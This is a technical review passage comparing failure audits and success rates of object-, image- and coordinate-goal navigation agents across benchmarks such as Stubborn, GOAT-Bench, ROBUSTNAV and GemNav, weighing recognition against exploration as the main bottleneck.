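| Sees the goal clearly but does not go to it | 13% |
| Finds the goal but stops a few centimetres too far away | 8% |
| Reaches a valid goal that has no label in the scan | 6% |
| Stops at a similar category, such as an armchair instead of a sofa | 6% |

Poor exploration is the largest single cause, at 33 percent, and Khanna and colleagues conclude that agents are most likely to fail because they explore ineffectively. When the causes are grouped, however, exploration and wrong floors make up 47 percent, while the three kinds of recognition error make up 38 percent, or 46 percent if stops slightly too far away are included. With those stops included, the two groups are practically tied, especially since a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about 9 points on the 33 percent for exploration.

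Two of the causes are as much about the test as the agent. An agent that stops at a real but unlabelled sofa has done what it was asked to do. The test also required the agent to stop within 10 centimetres of a position from which the goal is visible, and a looser rule would have turned many near misses into successes.

### Whether the category guides the search

An agent looking for a toilet should prefer a bathroom to a living room, and failing to do so could be one reason it explores poorly. *Stubborn* tested whether SemExp, the winner of the 2020 Habitat object-goal challenge, used the goal category to decide where to look.

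SemExp builds a top-down map with a separate layer for each object category. A trained planner uses this map and the goal category to choose a place to explore. When the goal appears on the map, the agent goes to it. The category can therefore help both to guide the search and to identify the goal.

With true object labels, SemExp succeeded in 56.5 percent of episodes. When the experimenters randomly shuffled the category layers, so that the planner might receive a sink labeled as a bed, success was 54.7 percent. In a separate run, they gave the planner the wrong goal, such as a toilet when the agent was looking for a table, and success was 55.0 percent. The category hardly guided the search, so it must have helped the agent almost entirely by identifying the goal.

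The test cannot rule out a modest benefit from SemExp's planner. The accompanying audit of SemExp used 200 episodes, and if this test did too, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. The released version's map was also too small for Matterport3D's large buildings, which may have put the planner at a disadvantage. Because the result concerns only this planner, it does not show that knowledge of rooms and furniture is useless for finding things.

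A much simpler method explored better than SemExp. The *Stubborn* agent heads for one corner of the map around it until it finds no way forward, then tries the next corner clockwise. To leave recognition out of the comparison, the experimenters counted an exploration as successful once the goal filled at least 0.8 percent of the camera image. The agent succeeded in 67 percent of episodes, compared with 58 percent for SemExp with the same help in avoiding collisions. Another rule-based method, which always heads for the edge of the explored area, also reached 58 percent.

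*Stubborn* also audits failures, using a list of causes adapted from Ye and colleagues. The audit covers SemExp, the version of Ye and colleagues' agent that tended to quit, and the paper's new agent. For Ye and colleagues' agent, the audit used both predicted and true object labels.

| Cause | SemExp | Ye and colleagues' agent, predicted labels | Ye and colleagues' agent, true labels | Stubborn agent |
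|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detection | 47.7% | 35.3% | 1.4% | 45.1% |
| Missed detection | 2.7% | 6.3% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Loop | 10.8% | 14.7% | 22.2% | 0.9% |
| Trapped | 10.8% | 12.5% | 13.9% | 8.0% |
| Explore | 8.1% | 8.9% | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| Stairs | 12.6% | 0.4% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| Other | 7.2% | 21.9% | 41.7% | 11.5% |

False detections, in which the agent mistakes another object for its goal, were the largest cause of failure for every agent that had to recognise objects from images. Providing true object labels nearly eliminated these errors.

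A problem's share of failures can rise without the problem becoming much more common. When Ye and colleagues' agent received true labels instead of predicted ones, looping rose from 14.7 to 22.2 percent of failures, but the success rate in the same table also rose, from 23.7 to 40.4 percent. Looping therefore ended about 11 percent of all episodes with predicted labels and 13 percent with true ones. This conversion is rough because the success rates come partly from other episodes, but it suggests that looping itself changed little. The large "other" share with true labels probably includes many early stops, because the list has no separate category for quitting.

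### The audits of 2025 and 2026

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, watched 1,000 episodes in five Gibson buildings. Their systems build a map of recognised objects, as SemExp does. They judged 120 of the episodes to be failures. In 68 of these, the agent misidentified an object, most often mistaking a bed for a sofa. In 17 it got trapped in a narrow space, in 15 it ran out of steps before exploring the whole building, and in 11 it ended up on the wrong floor. In another 7 it had located the goal but kept exploring because an error in its map made the goal seem unreachable. Other map errors caused the remaining 2 failures.

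The simulator counted 141 episodes as failures, but the human judges accepted 21 of them, about 15 percent, as successes.

A separate experiment in the study supports the emphasis on recognition. An object recogniser trained further on Gibson images raised success from 77.7 to 83.8 percent, with the same rule for choosing where to explore. Five robotics researchers who steered through the test buildings using the same camera images as the agents succeeded in 98 percent of episodes, so impossible episodes account for little of the agents' failure rate.

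In *CovNav*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether the goal was likely to be near objects the agent had already seen. They attributed to perception 45.5 percent of failures in Gibson, and 52.3 and 48.8 percent in two versions of HM3D. Navigation problems accounted for 28.5 to 35.2 percent, and wrong judgements by the language model for 19.2 to 21.2 percent.

Perception is the largest of the three groups, but it includes every timeout after a missed object, which other auditors might have counted as failed exploration. The language model's misjudgements also send the agent to the wrong places, so they could count as search failures. Search and navigation would then account for 48 to 55 percent of failures, about as many as perception. Wu and colleagues excluded some failures as anomalous, without saying how many.

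Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed counts in *STOPWATCH*. They taught a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, to imitate a rule-based explorer that knew where the objects were. In 3,000 HM3D episodes with goal categories it had not trained on, this agent came within 25 centimetres of a suitable viewing position in 76 percent but succeeded in only 52 percent. They trained another copy that also received a true list of the objects in view and the true distance to the goal before each action, and it succeeded in 89 percent.

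Of the first agent's 1,431 failures, 719 came after it had reached the goal's vicinity. In another 507 it stopped elsewhere without reaching the goal, and in the other 205 it ran out of steps before getting there. The copy with true information never stopped in the wrong place, and it failed to reach the goal in 182 episodes, down from 712. In most of its apparent search failures, therefore, the first agent had stopped searching too soon.

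Liu and colleagues then built a system with two separately trained models, one to describe the objects in view and the distance to the goal, and one to choose actions. The system failed in 703 of 2,309 episodes. They used rules to assign causes to the failures, comparing the first model's description with the truth at the end of each episode.

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after reporting a goal that was not in view | 241 | 34% |
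| Stopped too far from a visible goal after underestimating the distance | 183 | 26% |
| Reached the goal but did not report it, and ran out of steps | 62 | 9% |
| Failed despite a correct description | 90 | 13% |
| Ran out of steps without reaching the goal | 94 | 13% |
| Other | 33 | 5% |

The first three causes are errors of recognition or distance and make up 69 percent of the 703 failures. The agent never reached the goal's vicinity in 521 of the failures, or 74 percent. The two figures are compatible because in 427 of those 521 episodes the agent ended the search itself by stopping, so the 74 percent cannot all be attributed to exploration.

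Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Decide Before You Move* that detection, rather than search, limited success for books, bottles, clocks and cups, four of their ten goal categories. Their robot starts with a map of the walls and large furniture and plans a route past the furniture where the goal is most likely to be. This makes the search easier, so recognition should matter more than it does for an agent in an unknown building. They left these four categories out of their main comparison, and the robot succeeded in 70.3 percent of episodes with the other six.

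### One episode under several rules

An episode from Liu and colleagues shows how much a label depends on the labelling rule. LightNav-0, another vision-language model trained to navigate, was searching for a flower vase. At step 40 it was within 25 centimetres of a suitable viewing position, with the vase in view. It then turned away and stopped at step 280, 7.4 metres from the vase.

| Audit | Likely label |
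|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | "Commitment" if the vase filled more than 10 percent of the image, "detection" if it never filled more than that |
| Khanna and colleagues | Recognition failure, because the agent left a visible goal, or incorrect prediction, if it stopped in front of another object |
| *Stubborn* | Missed detection at step 40, or false detection at step 280 |
| Wu and colleagues | Perception |
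| Liu and colleagues, by outcome | Wrong stop after reaching the goal |

Under the first of these rules, the size of the vase in the image could determine whether the agent appears to have overlooked its goal or to have approached and abandoned it. Two of the other audits have a label for each of the agent's mistakes, and the judge has to choose whether to attribute the failure to the earliest mistake, not recognising the vase, or to the action that ended the episode, stopping at the wrong place.

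Liu and colleagues' rules for assigning causes would not settle this either. When an episode ends with a stop, the rules apply only to the last image before it, so the missed vase at step 40 would not count. If the agent had instead wandered until the step limit, the rules could have attributed the failure to the same miss.

### Has the bottleneck moved from exploration to recognition?

The largest cause of failure varied between audits. It was false detections in *Stubborn* in 2022, for agents that had won the 2020 and 2021 challenges, then exploration in 2023, and recognition in 2025 and 2026. The audits covered different agents, buildings and goal categories, any of which could explain the apparent shift from exploration to recognition after 2023.

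Comparing how much each agent improves with perfect recognition is more informative, because it does not require choosing a cause for each failure. Ye and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both did this in Matterport3D with the same 21 categories. The table adds Liu and colleagues' results for three wider sets of goals. These results use a corrected scoring rule and leave out episodes with faulty labels.

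| Test | Success with the system's own recognition | Success with true information | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues (2021), Matterport3D, 21 categories | 30.8% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Liu and colleagues (2026), Matterport3D, 21 categories | 49.9% | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, HM3D, new categories | 69.6% | 91.6% | 8.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, Matterport3D, wider set | 49.9% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
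| Liu and colleagues, HSSD, wider set | 56.4% | 77.1% | 22.9% |

In HM3D, recognition and distance errors are clearly the main problem for the newest system. Correcting them lowers the failure rate by 22 points, to 8 percent. In Matterport3D with 21 categories, the same correction lowers it by only 16 points, to 34 percent. In the wider Matterport3D set, it lowers the rate by 24 points, to 26 percent. The agent ran out of steps before reaching the goal in 280 of the 310 remaining failures in that set. The rule-based explorer that taught the agent reached only 75.8 percent of the goals, although it also had true information about the objects.

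The same system therefore has a different bottleneck in different buildings. If researchers moved an unchanged agent from Matterport3D to HM3D, recognition would account for more of its failures. The two rows for 21 categories suggest agents have improved at both recognising and finding goals, although the robots and training differed too much to measure either improvement exactly. True information may also help the search itself, since Liu and colleagues' agent receives a list of all the main objects in view, including those that indicate what kind of room it is in.

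There is better evidence that the goal category now guides exploration. When Wu and colleagues removed the language model's judgements, so that their agent explored without regard to what it had seen, success fell from 62.8 to 41.2 percent in the first version of HM3D and from 79.5 to 52.5 percent in Gibson. Each test had only 100 episodes, but the drops are too large to be chance. Shuffling the map had made almost no difference to SemExp. This contrast supports the view that part of the change since 2022 is real, at least for planners that use a language model's knowledge of homes.

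The choice of goals has also changed the mix of failures. Early tests mostly used large furniture as goals, while newer ones include many small objects. Liu and colleagues' recogniser most often missed small or thin objects such as hangers, bottles and books, and rarely missed beds or couches. When they gave their system the true list of objects and distance, success depended much less on goal size, so the small objects were hard to recognise rather than hard to reach. Feng and colleagues' difficult categories fit the same pattern.

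Stronger general-purpose models reduce this problem but run more slowly. Liu and colleagues replaced their recogniser with GPT-6 Astra, which was not trained for the task, and supplied the true distance to the goal. Success was 81.4 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for their own recogniser under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra reported visible goals 95.9 percent of the time, against 77.9 percent for their recogniser, but needed at least 9 seconds per step instead of 1. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, also reported more of the visible goals than their recogniser but reached only 72.9 percent success, because it too often reported objects that were not there.

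Faulty labels in the scans cause additional failures unrelated to these abilities. Under the original HM3D rules, an agent looking for a couch can fail by stopping at one labeled "sofa". Liu and colleagues merged 2,408 such names into 540 classes and removed 23 percent of the episodes, mainly because of missing or wrong labels. Their rule-based explorer scored 72 percent under the original rules and 96 percent after these corrections. As agents improve, they make more valid stops that can be rejected under the original rules, so label errors account for a larger share of their failures.

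### When the goal is a picture of one object

A picture of a particular object removes the problem of names but requires the agent to find that exact object. In *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images*, Krantz, Gervet and colleagues (2023) built a system with separate parts for exploring the building, matching points in the goal picture with points in the current view, marking the matched object on a map and moving to it. The system succeeded in 56 percent of HM3D episodes.

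With perfect recognition of the pictured object and perfect localisation, success rose to 84.5 percent, so errors in these two abilities explain about two thirds of the system's failures. The remaining 15.5 percent of episodes still failed, and the causes may have been exploration, movement or the step limit. Recognition is the larger problem, as it is with named objects.

The kind of mistake differs, though. An object-goal agent fails if it takes a sofa for a bed, but it may stop at any bed. An image-goal agent can recognise every bed correctly and still choose the wrong one. Suppose a house has four beds, the agent visits them in random order, and it wrongly accepts a bed that is not the pictured one 10 percent of the time. If it always recognises the right bed, it will succeed in

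$$\frac{1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3}{4} \approx 86\%$$

of episodes. The other 14 percent are failures that an object-goal agent in the same house could not have.

The same improvement will not necessarily fix both mistakes, either. A category recogniser should treat a child's bed and a double bed alike, but a system searching for one particular bed has to tell them apart. If two beds are the same model, it also has to compare their surroundings, and that comparison can fail when furniture layouts repeat, as happened in many of AnyImageNav's false matches.

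## Tests that change the goal type and keep the rest

Other test conditions can change a success rate as much as the type of goal does. In the point-goal tests described earlier, differences in the stopping limit, the position sensor, the building and the motion used in training each changed success rates by 50 points or more. Published success rates seem highest for point goals and lowest for object goals, but that order may partly reflect differences in these conditions.

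Object-goal and point-goal benchmarks usually also differ in the agent, the buildings and the stopping rule, so a gap between their scores cannot be attributed to the goal type. A fairer test keeps these the same and changes only the goal, though this is never entirely possible. An agent needs some estimate of its position to use coordinates, but can search for an object without one. A category also often has several correct destinations, while a photograph has one.

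### Faulty cameras and faulty motion

*ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) trained a point-goal agent and an object-goal agent in the same 60 RoboTHOR apartments, with the same kind of network, learning algorithm and reward. It then tested both in 15 new apartments, with about 1,100 episodes per goal type, while degrading either the camera images or the effects of the agents' actions. The table gives success rates for agents with a colour camera under the most severe version of each visual fault.

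| Fault | Point goals | Object goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 31.1% |
| Low lighting | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| Motion blur | 95.7% | 10.6% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 7.2% |
| Defocus blur | 75.9% | 5.0% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 9.0% |
| Narrower field of view | 42.5% | 9.8% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 33.6% | 6.8% |
| Constant error in movement | 92.8% | 31.5% |
| Random error in movement | 94.7% | 30.9% |
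| Drift to one side | 95.7% | 29.7% |
| One of the two turns fails | 20.6% | 4.2% |

With every visual fault, the object-goal agent lost a larger share of its successes than the point-goal agent did. In low lighting, for example, the object-goal agent lost 65 percent of its successes and the point-goal agent lost only 5 percent. The same was true with a dirty lens, even though the object-goal agent's success rate fell by 24 percentage points and the point-goal agent's by 65, because the object-goal agent's rate was only 31 percent to begin with.

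Results from agents that also had a depth camera, which the faults did not affect, help explain the difference. With depth images, the point-goal agent did as well with a dirty lens on its colour camera as with a clean one (98.9 percent against 98.5), but the object-goal agent still fell from 35.6 to 21.1 percent. The point-goal agent apparently used its colour camera mainly to find free space, which depth images show just as well, whereas they are much less useful for recognising an object such as a television.

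The milder motion faults hardly affected either agent. The point-goal agent's position-and-heading sensor probably protected it by letting it correct its course after each inaccurate move. The object-goal agent did not have this sensor, but it also kept no running estimate of a given location that the faults could make inaccurate.

The object-goal agent also trained for longer, at 300 million steps compared with 75 million for the point-goal agent. It had to stop within 1 metre of the object with the object in view, while the point-goal agent had to stop within 0.2 metres of its goal. The 68-point gap between them without any fault could therefore have several causes. Each agent's loss under a fault is more informative, because it is measured against the same agent's result without the fault.

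Chattopadhyay and colleagues also ended episodes automatically as soon as the goal was in range. This raised object-goal success by 7 points without faults and by 14 points with defocus blur and drift combined, but made little difference for point goals. Poor images evidently made it harder for the object-goal agent to decide when to stop, whereas the point-goal agent could rely on its coordinates.

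### Three kinds of goal in one episode

In *GOAT-Bench*, the same agent receives different kinds of goal in the same building. An episode consists of 5 to 10 subtasks, each with a new target. The goal type is random for each subtask: a category name, a picture of one particular object, or a description such as "a black leather couch next to coffee table". The agent begins each subtask where the last one ended and has 500 steps to stop within 1 metre of the target. It carries the same cameras and position-and-heading sensor throughout. The main test set has 2,669 subtasks in 36 HM3D buildings and no point goals.

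On the benchmark, a single learned policy succeeded in 12.3 percent of subtasks in new buildings and with new object categories. A chain of three learned policies, one for each goal type, succeeded in 29.5 percent under the same conditions.

The single policy received every goal through CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. A photograph of an oven and the word "oven" should therefore reach the policy in similar form. The chain encoded pictures with CroCo-v2, which learned from pairs of views of the same scene, and descriptions with BERT, a language model.

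The developers suggest two reasons for the single policy's low score. CLIP may capture too little of what distinguishes one couch from another, and reinforcement learning may work poorly over such long episodes. Their results for object categories in the training set favour the first reason. The single policy and the chain scored 25.7 and 25.8 percent on category names, but 16.8 and 29.2 percent over all goals. If the three goal types were equally common, the single policy averaged about 12 percent on pictures and descriptions, and the chain about 31 percent. If long episodes were the problem, the single policy should have done worse on category names too. Separate image-goal policies also did worse with CLIP than with CroCo-v2.

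This does not show that sharing a policy between goal types is itself harmful. Each policy in the chain trained on its own task until it stopped improving, while the single policy had 500 million steps for all three. Testing a single policy that used CroCo-v2 for pictures would have separated the effect of the encoder from the effect of sharing.

### GOAT-Bench scores up to 2026

The highest success rate had risen to 83.7 percent by September 2026. *NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) achieved this with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no training specific to navigation. The model calls tools to look around, move and consult a map, and keeps written records of where it has searched. It uses position estimates based on its camera images rather than the simulator's exact position. It completed every subtask in 36.9 percent of episodes.

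Memory contributes much more to this system than to the single policy of 2024, which lost only 2 points when the experimenters erased its memory between subtasks. With another model, Opus 5, Zhao and colleagues measured 81.5 percent success for the full system and 66.8 percent when nothing carried over between subtasks.

Many of the scores published in between are not comparable, even though they are reported under the same benchmark name. *HIMM* (2026) reports 72.8 percent on a subset of 278 subtasks, with one episode per building. The subset may matter little, since NavHarness with GPT-4o scored 77.6 percent on it and 78.3 percent on the full set. The rules of movement probably matter more. *AnyGoal* (James, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) reports that some systems use the simulator's own route planner to travel directly to a chosen point, and a camera with a 120-degree view instead of a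 42-degree one.

One of those systems, 3D-Mem, stores snapshots of the building. Its success rate is reported as 69.1 percent in the NavHarness comparison, 62.9 percent in the AnyGoal comparison and 28.8 percent in *GoalVLM* (James, Habel and colleagues, 2026). *GoalVLM* also compares its own system's 55.8 percent, measured only on category names, with other systems' scores for all three goal types.

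The stopping limit varies as well. *Ask to Evolve* (2026) describes an agent that can ask a person questions about its target. In one episode, the agent found the right bookcase and stopped 0.73 metres away, which counted as a failure under the 0.25-metre limit but would have been a success under the benchmark's original 1-metre limit. In all its recorded failures, the agent had identified the correct object but stopped too far away.

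### Categories, pictures and descriptions compared

AnyGoal's results allow a cleaner comparison of goal types because the benchmark assigns the types at random and the system searches the same way for each. With no training of its own, AnyGoal uses a ready-made detector to look for the target and a vision-language model to rate the unexplored areas. One or more robots add these findings to a shared map of where the target is likely to be.

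| Number of robots | Category name | Picture | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3% | 37.0% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 46.4% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 63.1% | 53.0% | 51.3% |

Each figure comes from more than 800 subtasks. With one robot, the 17-point gap between categories and pictures is too large to be chance, but the difference between pictures and descriptions could be. The obvious explanation for the larger gap is that any chair satisfies the goal "chair", while a picture or description requires a particular one, but the paper leaves this unclear. It accepts a stop within 1 metre of "any instance of the goal" and doesn't explain how this applies to pictures. If any object of the pictured category counted, pictures would have as many valid destinations as category names, and the gap would need another explanation.

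Going from one robot to three raised success by 16 to 17 points when the goal was a picture or description, and by 9 points when it was a category name. Several robots cover a house faster and are more likely to come across the one correct object, so the difficulty of searching probably explains part of the original gap between goal types.

James and colleagues also divided failures into false stops, where the system stopped more than 1 metre from the target, and exhausted budgets, where it did not stop within 500 steps. They repeated the two-robot test with different detectors.

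| Detector | Successes | False stops | Exhausted budgets | False stops as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | 1,134 | 884 | 649 | 57.7% |
| GroundedSAM | 1,202 | 890 | 577 | 60.7% |
| SAM3 | 1,412 | 1,008 | 249 | 80.2% |

They conclude that a better detector moves the main problem from finding a candidate to verifying it. The counts support a weaker conclusion, because false stops were already the more common failure with the weakest detector. When SAM3 replaced YOLO-World, 400 fewer runs exhausted their budget, 278 more succeeded, and 124 more ended in a false stop. False stops rose sharply as a share of failures mainly because the other failures became rare. Half of the false stops with SAM3 came within 41 steps, so the system often accepted a wrong object near the start of its search. The counts combine all three goal types, so they don't show whether pictures cause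 more false stops than names.

A change of model can also affect goal types differently. *CGFM-Nav* (2026) reports that on part of *GOAT-Bench*, an earlier system, MSGNav, fell from 59.1 to 46.6 percent success on image goals when the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B replaced GPT-4o. CGFM-Nav, which has a better memory for guiding exploration, used the same small model and outperformed MSGNav with GPT-4o on category names and descriptions, but reached only 53.4 percent on image goals. Better exploration could make up for a weaker model when the goal was in words, but not when the agent had to compare images in detail.

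### A robot given a picture, a position or both

*GOAT-Bench* leaves out coordinate goals, but *GemNav* (Böhm, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested them against picture goals on a real robot. Its network is a small version of Google's Gemma 4 model, adapted using 8.7 hours of recorded robot drives. The same trained network accepts a goal picture, a goal position or both. The paper calls the position a "2D pose", although it has no heading. At each step the network predicts eight waypoints in the robot's egocentric frame and whether the robot has arrived. The robot's odometry is used to update the goal position as the robot moves.

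For comparison, the experimenters ran OmniVLA, which Hirose and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model accepts language, positions and images as goals and was trained on about 9,500 hours of data. The table gives average distances from the goal on a clear outdoor route of 10 to 12 metres, with five runs from each of two starting headings.

| Goal | GemNav, first heading | GemNav, second heading | OmniVLA, first heading | OmniVLA, second heading |
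|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.41 m | 0.20 m | 1.77 m | 1.13 m |
| Position | 0.43 m | 0.39 m | 0.32 m | 0.48 m |
| Both | 0.42 m | 0.42 m | 0.22 m | 0.91 m |

GemNav's distances to the goal are measured from where the robot stopped by itself. OmniVLA has no way to stop, so its distances are measured from the closest point it reached, which favours it. OmniVLA came much closer to the goal when given a position than when given a picture. Adding the picture to the position helped from one heading but hurt from the other.

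GemNav did about equally well with every kind of goal, but its final distance is a poor measure of how precisely it had located the goal. Whenever it was given the goal's position, it stopped 0.39 to 0.49 metres away on average, even on much harder courses. It had probably learned to stop at about that distance, because in training the goals it had to drive towards were at least half a metre away, and examples close to the goal taught it to report arrival.

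Böhm and colleagues also compared predicted waypoints with recorded drives, and here the goal types differ a lot. In recordings from a new environment, the last waypoint was on average 3.64 metres off when the goal was a picture and 0.19 metres off when it was a position. This comparison exaggerates the difference, however, because the correct last waypoint is the goal itself. A network that receives the position only has to copy it. The network receives each coordinate rounded to one of 64 values across 30 metres, so the values are 0.47 metres apart. Copying the rounded position would give an average error of

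$$0.47 \times \frac{\sqrt{2} + \ln(1 + \sqrt{2})}{6} \approx 0.18 \text{ metres},$$

almost exactly the error they measured.

The average error over all eight waypoints is a better comparison. It was 2.09 metres with a picture alone, 0.78 metres with a position alone and 0.75 metres with both, so the picture added little once the network had the position. The robot can still reach the goal when its predictions from a picture are inaccurate, because it makes a new prediction at every step and its view resembles the picture more as it gets closer.

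GemNav used a picture alone only on the clear route. A version that also received four earlier camera images reached the pictured goal in only 3 of 10 trials, and Böhm and colleagues say that stopping at pictured goals needs improvement. Their obstacle courses mainly show that having a goal's position is not enough to find a route to it. In an industrial yard with dead ends, GemNav stopped an average of 0.44 metres from a goal given as a position, while OmniVLA's closest approach averaged 15.89 metres.

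### The same predicted futures with different scores

In *An Efficient and Multi-Modal Navigation System with One-Step World Model*, Shen, Meng and colleagues (2026) keep the goal out of the trained network. Their world model receives the current camera image and a possible path, and predicts 11 images the camera would record along that path. A planner proposes 32 paths, scores the predicted results, and uses the best five to propose new paths. It repeats this for five rounds.

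Only the score depends on the goal type. For a goal picture, it measures how closely the predicted images resemble the picture. For language, a model called SigLIP rates how well they fit an instruction. For coordinates $g$, the planner minimises

$$\alpha\,\lVert x_{\text{end}} - g \rVert - \beta\,\bar d,$$

where $x_{\text{end}}$ is the end of the path, $\bar d$ is the average depth in the centre of the predicted image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The second term steers the robot away from nearby obstacles.

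Shen and colleagues compared their system with OmniVLA and with NWM, an earlier world model that used the same planner and scores. The simulated tests had 150 episodes for each goal type, and the robot tests had 25.

| System and test | Picture | Language | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVLA, simulation | 36.7% | 62.7% | 40.0% |
| NWM, simulation | 43.3% | 51.3% | 52.7% |
| One-step model, simulation | 72.7% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
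| OmniVLA, robot | 52% | 56% | 76% |
| NWM, robot | 48% | 32% | 68% |
| One-step model, robot | 80% | 68% | 76% |

In simulation, each system did best with a different kind of goal, although NWM did only negligibly better with coordinates than with language. These results do not support a general ranking of goal types by difficulty.

The comparison with NWM suggests why the order changes. Replacing NWM with the new world model raised success with image goals by 29 points but did not improve success with coordinate goals. Image-goal success depends on details of the predicted images, so better predictions help it directly. Coordinate-goal success depends mainly on where a path ends, which the planner can compute without predicting images.

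Image goals also had an advantage in this test because the system followed a stored graph of views and received the next view along the route as its immediate goal. The score for coordinate goals uses straight-line distance, which can lead a robot into a dead end. The world model had also learned from 500 recorded routes in each simulated building, unlike an agent that enters an unfamiliar house.

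The choice of scoring model can matter more than the goal type. When CLIP replaced SigLIP, the success rate with language goals fell from 69.3 to 61.3 percent, a larger difference than the one between language and image goals.

### From pictures to names

If two kinds of goal reach a policy in the same form, training on one may be enough for both. The agent in *ZSON* (2022) trained on image goals and then searched for named objects without any object-goal training. CLIP's image encoder turned each goal picture into a vector during training, and its text encoder did the same for words such as "sink" when the same policy was tested.

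CLIP is trained to match each picture with its own caption rather than with other captions, so its encodings of a picture of a sink and of the word "sink" are similar but not identical. A policy can transfer between the two only if it relies on what the encodings have in common, such as which objects are present. To work out its relative pose, an image-goal agent needs details that the word does not provide, such as where the sink was in the picture and how large it looked.

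An encoding that suits both words and pictures may therefore be too coarse for finding the exact place a picture shows. The results in *GOAT-Bench* fit this explanation. Its single policy used CLIP for all goals and matched the chain of separate policies on category names but not on the other goals.

### Whether shared policies form a common goal code

ZSON's transfer depends on a shared representation of goals designed into the policy's input. A policy could also learn a shared representation internally. For example, after locating a refrigerator, an agent might store its position as "3 metres ahead, slightly left" whether the goal was given as a name, a picture or coordinates.

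A system can show the same behaviour without a shared code for goals. In Shen and colleagues' system, the goal never enters the world model, and the three goal types share only the predicted images. AnyGoal does have a common representation, a map of likely target locations, but its designers built that map into the system.

GemNav comes closest to providing evidence for a learned common code. The same final layers produce the waypoints for every kind of goal, and the last waypoint is an estimate of the goal's position. Those layers must therefore be able to decode the position whether the goal was given as a picture or as coordinates. But the network was trained directly to make this possible, and the final layers were trained on all the goal types together, so they could be decoding a different pattern of activity for each type.

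None of these studies tested a decoder across goal types, so none shows through decoding that a shared policy forms a common goal code by itself. Such a test could use a newer policy like the one in *VLingNav* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which handles both object and image goals with one network. Researchers could train a decoder to predict the target's direction from the network's activity in image-goal episodes, then apply it unchanged to object-goal episodes in the same buildings. They would have to use moments when the agent had already seen the target but it was out of view, because the decoder could get a visible target's direction from the current camera image. If the decoder worked for both goal types, they could alter the decoded direction and see whether the agent turned accordingly under each.
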